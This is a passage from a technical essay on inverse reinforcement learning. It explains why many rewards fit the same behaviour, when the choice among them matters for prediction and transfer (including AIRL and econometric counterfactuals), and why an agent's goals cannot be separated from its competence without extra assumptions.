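The same separation appears in the endless, discounted setting. This example adds a third state, C, to the earlier environment with states A and B. The agent starts in A, and no action in A or B leads to C. In C, "stay" keeps the agent there and "leave" takes it to A. As before, γ is 0.5 and λ is 1.

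| Change to the reward in C | Runs that start in A | Policy in C |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2.5 to "stay" and 5 to "leave" | Same | Same |
| Add 5 to "stay" only | Same | Odds of staying at least 148 times higher |

Adding 2.5 and 5 is potential shaping. It makes being in C worth 5 more, and "stay" needs only 2.5 because it also leads back to C, where the extra 5 counts for half. An observer who places the agent in C will notice if 5 has been added to "stay" alone, so that change is ambiguity about the policy, which more varied starting states remove. The observer will never notice the shaping, which is ambiguity about the reward because it remains even when the policy is completely known.

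### What the standard methods compute

Engineers who collect demonstrations often want a machine that does the same job as the demonstrator, and most of the standard methods serve that purpose. These methods mainly guarantee how closely the machine's behaviour matches the demonstrator's.

*Behavioural cloning* chooses the policy π that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable, by maximising the sum of log π(a|s) over the record. It infers no reward and needs no access to the environment. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2024 proof by Foster and colleagues about the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how much the runs of the expert and of the learned policy, or clone, differ in distribution. This distance shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number n of recorded runs grows, provided that the family of candidate policies contains the expert's policy and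 is not too large. A small distance also limits how much worse the clone can do than the expert under an unknown reward, as long as the clone works in the same environment from the same starting states.

Abbeel and Ng's approach, *feature matching*, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, θ·φ(s), with unknown weights θ. A policy's expected return is then θ·μ, where μ lists the expected discounted count of each feature. If the imitator's μ is within a distance ε of the expert's, their expected returns differ by at most ε for any weights of length 1 or less. The imitator can therefore do nearly as well as the expert even if nobody knows the weights. Suppose the mouse's features are reaching the cheese and reaching the upper right corner. In a training maze where the mouse reaches both on the fifth step, each has a discounted count of 0.66. Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½)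 all give the same return, so we can't tell which are correct by matching the counts.

*Maximum-entropy IRL* adds the assumption that the expert is soft-optimal, and does estimate the weights. It minimises

L(θ) = J*(θ) − θ·μ_demo

where μ_demo lists the average feature counts in the demonstrations and J*(θ) is the best score that any policy can achieve under the weights θ, including the bonus for randomness. If a weight rises slightly, the best score rises by that amount times the count of the feature that the current best policy already collects. The agent may also adjust its policy, but near an optimum this adds only a much smaller, second-order gain. The step that lowers the loss fastest is therefore

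μ_demo − μ(π_θ)

or demonstrated feature counts minus predicted ones. Suppose an agent chooses once between left and right, λ is 1, and the only feature is 1 for going left. The demonstrations go left in eight runs out of ten. A weight of 0 predicts 0.5, so the difference is 0.3 and the weight rises. At a weight of 1.39 the prediction is 0.8, the difference is zero, and the weight stops moving.

When the algorithm stops, it has matched the counts, but whether it has also found the weights depends on the shape of the loss. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the loss is flat in exactly those directions that change the weights without changing the distribution of runs. In the mouse's training mazes, moving weight from the corner to the cheese is such a direction. If there are no flat directions and the expert's reward belongs to the assumed family, the squared error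 in the weights also shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of runs. The error measure counts errors less in directions where the loss is nearly flat. The expert doesn't have to visit every state, since a weight learned in one state applies wherever the same feature occurs. This is a guarantee about the reward, but it assumes that the observer has listed the right features.

When transitions are random, luck can distort the inferred reward. If an expert on an icy floor happens to slip to the left in seven runs out of ten, the demonstrated counts suggest that it prefers the left a little more than it does. Choosing the reward that makes the expert's recorded choices most probable avoids this distortion, but the optimisation problem is then no longer convex in general, so a search may settle on a poor answer. It is not yet known whether any method for random transitions is both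 statistically optimal and practical to compute.

*Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL) needs no list of features. It trains a classifier, the discriminator, to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the imitator's, and trains the imitator to fool it. For each pair, the best possible discriminator outputs

D = d_expert/(d_expert + d_imitator)

where d is the discounted frequency with which each of them visits the state and takes the action. If the expert does so three times as often as the imitator, D is 0.75. When the imitator has caught up, D is 0.5 for every pair. The signal that trains the imitator therefore changes as the imitator improves, although the expert's preferences have stayed the same, and at a perfect match it carries no information about them. Kang concludes that GAIL is an imitation method and cannot recover a reward without further assumptions. Unlike cloning,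 it also has to run the imitator in the environment during training.

Some later methods return a reward, but it isn't necessarily the expert's. IQ-Learn, for example, fits a table of action values Q(s,a) to the expert's choices and computes the reward as Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')]. Kang shows that adding the same number to all the action values in a state doesn't change the fit to the expert's choices. The method settles on one reward because its designer added a penalty on large rewards. Adversarial IRL can recover more about the expert's reward by letting the reward depend only on the state, if the environment meets further conditions.

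### Imitators that rely on the wrong cue

An imitator can match the demonstrations closely and still have learned the wrong rule. Suppose a recording of a driver in traffic contains 1,000 moments, and the driver switches between braking and accelerating 20 times. The rule "repeat the previous action" gives the right answer 980 times without using any information about the traffic. But if the car is stationary with the brake on, the rule will keep the brake on forever.

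*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) identified this as a general problem for imitation. The imitator sees everything the expert sees, but doesn't know which inputs cause the expert's actions and which are only correlated with them. De Haan and colleagues reported signs of the problem in natural imitation tasks. They tested a remedy in simpler environments, where they deliberately added a misleading variable to the state, as *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes. Their method separates the input into distinct variables, trains policies that use different subsets of them, and runs policies in the environment to find out which subset works. The number of subsets doubles with each variable, so 20 variables give about a million. De Haan and colleagues said they had validated the remedy only in the synthetic settings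 and left realistic ones to future work.

Measuring an imitator's error on recorded data, the usual test, can miss the problem entirely. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* that confused imitators have a low error on recorded data but perform poorly once they are in control. The previous action in the recorded data is always the expert's, but in deployment it is the imitator's own, so the imitator can go on copying itself. More runs of the same kind may not help. The 20 switches in the driving example contradict pure copying, but they hardly affect the average error. If the cue and the true cause always change together in the record, both rules fit it perfectly, and nothing in the record can resolve the ambiguity about the policy.

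Later remedies add information that the demonstrations lack. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* assumes that the previous action is the misleading cue, which lets it train an imitator without access to the environment. Pfrommer and colleagues change the initial state of the system to find variables that the imitator should ignore. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never discards a variable that influences the expert, and they apply it to simulations of balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with a jointed arm. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where human demonstrators looked. It also describes an earlier method, OREO, that randomly hides whole objects in the image during training so that the imitator cannot depend on any one of them. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) treats misleading actions and misleading state variables as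 standard tests for imitation methods, so the 2019 finding now also serves as a benchmark.

### Predicting what an agent will do somewhere new

An observer can use a reward to predict what an agent would do in unseen states by combining it with knowledge of the environment and a behavioural model. For example, if the mouse enters a maze with a new arrangement of walls but the cheese is still in the upper right corner, the cheese reward and the corner reward both imply the shortest route to that corner. The observer can therefore predict the route without knowing which reward is right.

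This works because the observer has considered only two rewards. If the observer instead allows any reward for a soft-optimal agent, the policy in the seen states can be combined with any policy in the unseen states that gives every action some probability. The formula for rewards that fit a policy then gives a reward for each such combination, so the record gives no reason to prefer one guess about the unseen states over another.

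*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that maximum-entropy IRL and behavioural cloning over a family of policies are the same optimisation problem if the candidate rewards are λ log π for every policy π in that family. These are the flat rewards from the two-state example, and an observer who uses them gains nothing over cloning. IRL predicts more than cloning only when the restriction on rewards adds information about the agent that the restriction on policies does not. A neural network trained by cloning also produces some action in a new state, but that action depends on how the network happens to generalise from its training data.

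Whether to restrict policies or rewards should therefore depend on which is simpler for the agent. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* recommends IRL when a few features describe the reward but the policy is hard to write down, and cloning when the policy is easy to write down but the reward needs many features. IRL suits a mouse that wants cheese, because its goal takes one number to describe while its policy needs a direction for every square of every maze. Cloning is the better choice for a mouse that has memorised a string of turns.

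If the candidate rewards predict different behaviour in the new situation, the observer's prediction depends entirely on their prior beliefs. Suppose the observer initially gives the cheese reward a probability of 70% and the corner reward 30%. Each training run is equally probable under either reward, so Bayes' rule leaves these probabilities unchanged after any number of runs. When the cheese moves to the lower left, the observer is still 70% confident that the mouse will go there. An algorithm that returns a single reward also relies on prior assumptions, but it doesn't report how probable that reward is. Skalse and colleagues note that if the states an agent can reach in the new environment are very different from those in the old one, the learned reward there depends mostly on the algorithm's *inductive bias*, its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well.

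Some methods include safeguards for unseen states. Kang describes one that estimates a reward from a fixed record of behaviour and adds a penalty to stop the estimated values from growing too large outside the data. Kang considers the penalty useful, and it does help keep an imitator close to the recorded behaviour. But it can't reveal what the expert would do elsewhere, because the designer simply assumes that values outside the data are low.

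Wrong cues can also mislead an observer who learns a reward instead of a policy. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports a study of three robot tasks in which algorithms learned rewards from people's comparisons of pairs of trajectories. Causal confusion about the reward occurred even with many comparisons.

A model can also misread preferences if it includes options that people didn't have. Someone who never takes the bus may dislike buses, or may live where none runs. If the model wrongly includes a bus among the options, a flexible reward will fit the record by making buses unattractive, and the model's forecast of demand for a new bus line will be too low. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on how people choose routes and daily activities, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that unavailable alternatives and observation errors can distort an inferred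 reward in this way. They accept accurate predictions of withheld trajectories as evidence that a model predicts well, but only for the population, network and actions in the data. To check whether a model has recovered preferences, they call for interventions or for data in which the true preferences are known, and they find that evidence from actual interventions in transport is still limited.

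## When does it matter which of the fitting rewards was inferred?

Whether the choice of fitting reward matters depends on what the observer wants to know. An observer can use either the cheese reward or the corner reward to predict the mouse's route through a training maze, but needs the right one to predict where the mouse will run once the cheese has moved.

Skalse and colleagues make this precise with the idea of *ambiguity tolerance*. Let f(R) stand for the data that an agent with reward R would produce, and g(R) for the answer to the question if R is the agent's reward. The question tolerates the ambiguity of the data if, for all rewards R₁ and R₂,

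f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

If this holds, all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same answer, and the observer can use whichever is easiest to find.

### Acting in the same environment

It usually doesn't matter which of the fitting rewards was inferred if the reward is used only to compute the best behaviour in the environment that the data came from. Suppose a soft-optimal mouse takes a wrong turn one time in five. Its policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution over successor states, neither of which changes which actions are optimal in that maze. An observer can therefore work out the route the mouse would take if it made no mistakes, whereas copying the mouse would also copy its mistakes.

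Skalse and colleagues find the same for almost every kind of data they catalogue. An optimal agent's runs depend on so little of the reward that an observer can compute them from nearly any other kind of data. The exception is noiseless comparisons, which, as in the coin-toss game, don't show whether a sure reward is better than a gamble.

The answers to other questions about the same environment do depend on which of the fitting rewards was inferred. If an exactly optimal mouse always takes the best of three routes, its behaviour doesn't show which of the other two is better.

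### The Lucas critique

The choice of reward matters most for questions about a changed environment, where the Lucas critique applies. In the standard example, unemployment was lower in past years when inflation was higher. A government that raises inflation to create jobs may not get them, because workers and firms come to expect the inflation and set wages and prices accordingly. The usual remedy is to estimate what the government's policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and firms' technology, and to compute the new behaviour from that.

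Inverse reinforcement learning has much the same motivation. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces it to the idea that the reward, rather than the policy, is the most transferable description of a task.

But inferring a reward is not enough to avoid the Lucas critique. The flat reward, for instance, is only the old decision rule written as a reward, so a forecaster who uses it to predict behaviour in a new environment makes the mistake Lucas described. To avoid this, the forecaster has to consider which variables the reward depends on.

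### Rewards for actions and rewards for results

In the two-state example, the B-favouring reward misled the observer after the exchange because its adjustment for arriving in B was still attached to the old action.

The same can happen with any shaped reward written on pairs (s, a), which has the form

r₂(s,a) = r₁(s,a) + γE_old[Φ(s')] − Φ(s)

where E_old is the average under the old dynamics. Harmless shaping in the new environment would need the average under the new dynamics, E_new. The reward is therefore wrong by

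γ(E_old[Φ(s')] − E_new[Φ(s')])

for each state and action. This is zero wherever the dynamics have stayed the same. But suppose the left passage at a junction leads to a red room with a potential of 10 and the right passage to a blue room with a potential of 0, and γ is 0.9. If a builder swaps the passages, the reward for turning left becomes 9 too high and the reward for turning right 9 too low, wherever the cheese is. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the deterministic version of this argument to explain why rewards from standard IRL methods can fail in new surroundings.

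Shaping on transitions is harmless under any dynamics, but only if the discount factor stays the same. If the new agent discounts by γ' instead of γ, the old shaping equals the correct shaping for γ' plus an extra reward of (γ − γ')Φ(s') on every step. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the mouse loses 0.9 in reward each time it arrives in the red room. This problem could arise when an engineer infers a reward from impatient people and gives it to a more patient machine.

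### A reward that new dynamics leave unconstrained

Even an observer who learns a reward on whole transitions cannot determine the reward for each separate result, because reward can be redistributed over successor states without changing the expected reward for each state and action.

Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues applies to any true reward R₁, old dynamics τ₁, new dynamics τ₂ and function L(s,a). It shows that some reward R₂ is a redistribution of R₁ under τ₁, and so fits the old behaviour exactly, but has an average of L(s,a) under τ₂ at every state and action where the two dynamics differ.

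This can be proved one state and action at a time. For each pair, R₂ is a list of numbers, one for each next state. Its average under the old probabilities must equal that of R₁, and its average under the new probabilities must equal L(s,a). Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, because each sums to one, so some R₂ always meets both of these linear conditions.

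The change in dynamics can be small. On the icy floor, the mouse lands left or right with equal probability and gets 1 either way. Suppose the ice wears unevenly, so that the mouse now lands left 60% of the time and right 40%. A reward of −504 for the left and 506 for the right averages 1 on the old ice but −100 on the worn ice. A mouse with the true reward would cross the ice as before, but a machine with the learned reward would go a long way round to avoid it.

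The theorem shows that such a reward exists, not that a learning algorithm would choose it. Most algorithms would avoid −504 and 506 when 1 and 1 fit equally well. Modest outside knowledge also helps. If the observer knows that neither result has a negative reward, both rewards must lie between 0 and 2, and the average on the new ice must lie between 0.8 and 1.2. This knowledge helps less in a deterministic environment, where the old behaviour places no limit on the reward for results that never occurred.

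Skalse and colleagues also note that the theorem relies on rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, it already equals its average over next states, so redistribution can't change it. Restricting rewards this way removes the redistribution problem but brings back the problem from the maze with the red and blue rooms, because any shaping must then be expressed as a function of state-action pairs. A reward that depends only on the current state can avoid both problems.

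### Adversarial IRL

Fu and colleagues built a method on this idea, called *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL). It works like GAIL, except that the classifier must have the form

D = exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a|s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

Here π is the imitator's policy, g is meant to be the reward, and h is a potential that is meant to absorb any shaping. When the imitator matches the expert, the best classifier outputs 0.5 everywhere, which requires f = log π(a|s). For a soft-optimal expert with λ = 1 in a deterministic environment,

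log π(a|s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s)

where r is the true reward and V the value function. The two expressions have the same form, so g can equal r and h can equal V. Without this structure, f would just be the flat reward.

We still need to know whether any other state reward fits. One that does must differ from r by a shaping term γφ(s') − φ(s), and since neither reward depends on the action, this term can't either. So φ must have the same value in all the states that the agent can reach from s in one step. Fu and colleagues call two states *linked* if some state leads to both in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Their *decomposability condition* requires all states to be linked. If it holds, φ is the same everywhere, and the two rewards differ only by a constant.

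Ordinary environments can fail to meet this condition. On a chessboard, a mouse that must move to a neighbouring square on every step alternates between black and white squares. No square leads to both colours, so the colours are not linked. In an endless run, adding 1 to the reward of every black square would not change what the mouse does, because it visits a black square every second step whichever way it moves. If the mouse could also stand still, the squares would be linked.

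The earlier environment with states A and B meets the condition. Up to a constant, only one state reward fits the policy there, and it is 2.77 higher in B than in A. After the two actions in A swap effects, this reward implies that the agent chooses "switch" with probability 0.20, while the three rewards considered earlier implied 0.80, 0.33 and 0.58. The state-only assumption therefore gives a definite answer, but that answer is badly wrong if the agent likes switching for its own sake.

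Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. Taken literally, this is too strong, because adding potential-based shaping, which depends on both the current and the next state, also preserves the optimal policy under all dynamics.

### How well the learned rewards transferred

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in randomly generated environments with 16 states and four actions, where the agent got a reward of 1 for acting in one particular state. AIRL recovered the true reward when the learned reward could depend only on the state, but recovered a shaped one when it could also depend on the action. They then replaced the transition probabilities and computed new policies from the learned rewards. The state-only reward led to optimal performance, while the state-action reward did only slightly better than choosing actions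 at random.

In a second test, a simulated point had to reach a goal in a small maze. During training it had to go around the wall on the left, but in the test it had to go around on the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The state-action rewards favoured the old path, which the wall now blocked.

The third test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that learned to run forwards. The experimenters then shrank and disabled two of its front legs, so that it needed a different gait. They scored each method by its average over five runs:

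| What the disabled ant learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| The true reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| A state-only reward from an earlier adversarial method | −43.4 |
| GAIL's policy from the intact ant, with no retraining | −58.8 |

AIRL's ant turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs, while the other methods' ants failed to move forward. However, it reached only about 41% of the score that the true reward produced. This is good evidence that the learned reward transferred something useful, but also that it was not equivalent to the true reward in practice.

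Restricting the reward to states lowered AIRL's score when the environment stayed the same. On Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running task, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a state-action reward and 891.9 with a state-only one. This is probably because the task's usual score subtracts a penalty for forceful movements, which a state-only reward can't represent.

### Corrections to the guarantee

Kang finds that AIRL's guarantee holds only under four conditions: the reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, the states are sufficiently connected and covered by the data, and training matches the expert exactly. If any condition fails, the shaping ambiguity can return.

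The condition on dynamics is easy to overlook. When chance affects the next state, the argument about linked states shows only that the *average* of φ is the same for every action, which is much weaker. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with three states. The first and third are traps that the agent never leaves, and from the second it moves to each of the three with probability 1/3. All three states are linked, but Zhang and colleagues argue that AIRL can't recover the reward. They propose replacing decomposability with the condition

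rank(P − I) = n − 1

where P is the table of transition probabilities under the optimal policy, I is the identity matrix, and n is the number of states. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that this condition holds naturally in large environments.

The new condition isn't sufficient either. Suppose there are two states, and a coin toss decides which comes next whatever the agent does. Both states are linked, and P − I has rank 1, as required. But the agent's actions make no difference, so a soft-optimal agent chooses at random whatever the state rewards are, and no method could learn those rewards from its behaviour. The rank condition doesn't rule out this case because P averages over the agent's actions, whereas behaviour reveals preferences among states only if different actions lead to different futures. Kang's exact requirement is that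 a potential must be constant if, in each state, its expected next value is the same under every action.

Zhang and colleagues show that if the algorithm training the imitator adds its own bonus for randomness, the recovered reward contains a term that depends on the old policy, and therefore on the old dynamics. They recommend leaving the bonus out while learning the reward and adding it only when training in the new environment.

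*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that conditions sufficient for transfer when the observer knows the expert's whole policy don't guarantee it when the observer has only a limited set of demonstrations. For a single expert, the paper gives a sufficient condition for the reward to transfer under small changes in the dynamics.

### Predictions that don't need the true payoffs

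AIRL is designed to find the one reward that works everywhere. Econometricians who study dynamic discrete choice ask a less demanding question, which is what predictions are the same for every payoff function (their term for reward) that fits. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) work out when this happens. They call a *counterfactual* (a prediction about changed conditions) identified if it is the same under every model that fits the data, which is the same idea as ambiguity tolerance.

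Their starting point is the result of Rust and of Magnac and Thesmar that choices leave one free number per state. We can take these numbers to be the payoffs f_J of some reference action J. The payoffs of any other action a are then

f_a = A_a f_J + b_a, with A_a = (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)⁻¹

where P_a and P_J are the transition tables for the two actions, and b_a depends only on things the observer can estimate from the data. Now suppose a government adds a known amount to some payoffs and also changes the dynamics, so that A_a becomes A'_a. If we write the same equation for the new conditions and subtract, the unknown payoffs affect the new choices only through the term

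(A_a − A'_a)f_J

This term is zero if the dynamics stay the same, so the prediction is identified even though the payoffs are not. If the dynamics change, the term is generally nonzero. For the prediction to be identified, the part of the payoffs that the data don't determine must have no effect on behaviour under the new conditions.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the agent's behaviour after an action is removed from its options is also identified, provided that the removal doesn't alter the dynamics among the remaining states in certain ways. This relies on the agent's choices being noisy, since an agent that always took its best action would never reveal its second choice. The effect of changing a payoff by a percentage is usually not identified, because the size of the change depends on the unknown payoff. What one group would do with another group's payoffs is also not identified,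 except in special cases.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues compare an identified prediction with an unidentified one in a study of American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier model by Scott set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero. Kalouptsidi's team added data on land resale prices, which they treated as a measure of the value function, and rejected Scott's assumption that those costs were zero. Scott's model and theirs predicted the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns. But the models predicted responses in opposite directions to an increase in the cost of replanting, which is similar to a tax on fertiliser.

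### Why setting a payoff to zero is not harmless

A firm's decision to enter a market shows how the problem arises. Suppose that entering costs 20, that the firm earns 3 a year after paying fixed costs of 1, and that it can sell its equipment for a scrap value of 10 when it leaves. The discount factor is 0.9. Economists who see only when firms enter and leave can't estimate all of these amounts, so they commonly set one to zero. The table gives two such choices, with the other amounts adjusted to fit the same behaviour (the numbers are invented).

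| | True payoffs | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 20 | 11 | 29 |
| Yearly profit | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Gain from entering and leaving a year later | −11 | −11 | −11 |
| Same, with a subsidy of 5 for entry | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Same, if the government pays half the entry cost | −1 | −5.5 | +3.5 |

All three columns fit the old data equally well and give the same prediction for the subsidy of 5. Their predictions differ when the government pays half the entry cost, because half of 29 is much more than half of 11. In the last column, a firm could make money by repeatedly entering and leaving. Kalouptsidi and colleagues found this pattern in a numerical model of entry and exit, where setting fixed costs to zero exaggerated the predicted effect of a proportional subsidy on turnover, and setting the scrap value to zero could reverse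 its direction. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, list the biases from normalising payoffs among the problems common to models of forward-looking agents.

Predicting behaviour correctly is also not enough to measure welfare. If the government closed a firm without compensation, the owner would lose the difference in value between being in the market and being out of it. In the table, setting the scrap value to zero reduces this loss by 10 without changing the firm's behaviour. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, note a milder form of the problem: knowing a player's payoffs up to a constant is enough to predict its best response to new conditions, but not to determine its absolute welfare.

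Economists can avoid an arbitrary zero by assuming something that economic theory supports, such as that a farmer's payoff from a crop rises with its market profitability. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, show that such assumptions can sometimes determine the payoffs without fixing any of them in advance. The assumptions can also narrow down the discount factor, which most studies simply set between 0.9 and 0.99. For one group of farmers in Iowa, Hao and colleagues estimated that it lay between 0.681 and 0.848. An economist who assumed 0.95 for these farmers would infer the wrong payoffs even with the right normalisation. The assumed form of the randomness in people's choices also affects the inferred payoffs, and *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) points out that this assumption enters twice,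 when the economist estimates the payoffs and when the economist uses them to predict behaviour under new conditions.

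## What if we do not know how well the agent pursues its reward?

The observer in the previous sections knew how the agent turns its reward into behaviour, but observers of people rarely know this. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects the work to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. Someone who takes the student for a good planner might conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline. Someone who knows that people tend to underestimate how long tasks take would conclude that the student wanted to finish on time. They disagree about the goal, despite seeing the same behaviour, because they disagree about the student's competence.

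### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a planner

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats the agent's competence as a second unknown. It calls the rule that turns a reward into a policy a *planner*. An agent with planner p and reward R has the policy p(R). The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and blind spots. An observer who knows the policy π looks for pairs (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

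Every reward belongs to at least one such pair. For any reward R, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward it is given. Then p(R) = π, so even complete knowledge of the agent's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward.

For example, suppose the mouse always takes the shortest route to the cheese. All the explanations in this table predict every one of its moves:

| Planner | Reward | What the mouse is like |
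|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest long-run return | 1 for reaching the cheese | It wants cheese and is good at getting it |
| *Greedy*: picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move it actually makes, 0 for any other | It likes each step for its own sake |
| *Indifferent*: makes the mouse's moves whatever the reward is | 0 everywhere | It wants nothing |
| *Anti-greedy*: picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move it actually makes, 0 for any other | It dislikes every step it takes |
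| Picks the action with the lowest long-run return | −1 for reaching the cheese | It hates cheese and always does the worst thing for itself |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle explanations *degenerate*. The greedy one uses the same kind of reward as the earlier bottle cap example. The last explanation reverses both the planner and the reward of the first, and the two reversals cancel out.

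Someone who wanted to help the mouse would put out more cheese if the first explanation were right and remove it if the last were right. No cautious policy works for every reward either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a helper does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss for some reward in the allowed range.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the intended explanation

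An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do when many theories fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. K(p, R) is the complexity of a pair, and K(π) is the complexity of the policy. Their argument has three steps.

1. Any pair that fits also provides a program for the policy, which computes the pair and then applies the planner to the reward. So K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a, where a is the length of the instruction to apply one to the other.
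2. A short program can turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, it gives a reward of 1 to whatever action the policy takes and adds an instruction to pick the action with the highest reward. So K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + b, where b is the length of these additions.
3. Together these give K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + a + b for *every* pair that fits, including the simplest. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a + b of the minimum.

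The reversed explanation needs only two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward, so its complexity is also within a small constant of the original's.

The size of these constants matters. Complexity depends on the programming language, and switching languages can change it by an arbitrarily large constant. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could invent a language in which the program for the intended pair is the single symbol "0". They exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, meaning one where constructions like those above are short, but how short they must be is a matter of judgement.

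Even in a reasonable language, the three steps show only that the degenerate pairs are at most slightly more complex than the intended one. The shortest description of the mouse's moves in every possible maze is probably "take the shortest route to the cheese", which already contains a planner and a reward. The greedy explanation would then be this description plus some extra instructions. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each additional bit of program, so 20 extra bits would make the greedy explanation about a million times less probable than the intended one. The prior does less to favour the intended explanation over the reversed one, because an instruction to find the minimum is about as long as one to find the maximum.

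Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need a further claim to show that simplicity favours the wrong explanation for people. They conjecture that any pair that matches our judgements about human rationality is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue for this partly by pointing to how detailed human biases are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to get such details right, but so would a complete description of the person's behaviour, which already includes what they would pay. This argument shows that people are complicated, but not that the intended pair is more complicated than the policy.

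Armstrong and Mindermann's second argument is better because it concerns information that isn't in the behaviour. To split a policy into a goal and a planner, someone has to decide which actions are mistakes, and people disagree about this. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviours in systematically different ways. In a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If a reasonable split depends on who makes it, describing it must take information beyond the policy. This is plausible, though people could also disagree because some are wrong about a fairly simple fact. Armstrong and Mindermann add that nobody has yet found a simple procedure for making the split, which they call indicative but not a proof.

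Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the degenerate pairs close to the minimum complexity, if planners can read the program that computes the reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but an explanation could still divide the complexity in any proportion by using the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy planner in the rest.

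### Why more environments are not enough

If the observer knows that the mouse is exactly optimal, watching it in enough different mazes removes Amin and Singh's experimental unidentifiability. This doesn't work when the planner is also unknown. If the mouse follows the cheese to the lower left, it may want cheese and be competent, or hate cheese and reliably act against its own wishes. The greedy explanation also still fits, as long as its reward includes the moves in the new maze. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the agent would do in every state, so no further observations could help.

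Varying the environment helps more if the agent plans the same way everywhere. Shah and colleagues assume this for sufficiently similar environments. They also require the planner to be simple, which counts against a planner that follows a different arbitrary rule in each maze. But a planner that always minimises return is as simple and consistent as one that always maximises it, so the observer still can't distinguish an optimal agent with reward R from a perfectly anti-rational one with reward −R.

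Shah and colleagues consider two assumptions that could exclude the reversed explanation: that the agent is close to optimal, or that the observer already knows the reward in some tasks and can see how well the agent does there. They say only that the impossibility result does not make methods using either assumption "obviously fail", which does not prove that these methods can identify the reward.

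An observer can also assign probabilities to planners in advance. As with the cheese and corner rewards, though, watching the mouse won't change the relative probabilities of two explanations that predict the same moves. Few people would worry about a 1% chance that the mouse hates cheese and is perfectly anti-rational. Cases like the student's are harder, because a strange preference and an ordinary bias are both believable.

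### Which errors in the behavioural model are harmless?

Most methods avoid the problem by assuming how the agent plans, for example that it is exactly or noisily optimal. The assumption will be at least slightly wrong for people, so we need to know how much the error affects the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who has unlimited data from an agent that follows one behavioural model but interprets the data with another. They ask whether the inferred reward is guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one or, as a stricter test, to rank all policies in the same order.

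| What the observer assumes | When the optimal policies are right | When the ranking of all policies is right |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | Only if the assumption is correct and the agent shows every optimal action | Not guaranteed even if the assumption is correct |
| Boltzmann rationality | If the agent gives every action some probability and its most probable actions are exactly the optimal ones | If the agent is Boltzmann-rational, with any amount of noise |
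| Soft optimality | No simple condition | If the agent is soft-optimal, with any weight λ on randomness |

An observer who assumes the agent is exactly optimal must treat each mistake as a preference. Assuming Boltzmann rationality is much safer. Even if the agent takes the best action nine times out of ten and otherwise picks at random, the observer will still identify the best action in every state.

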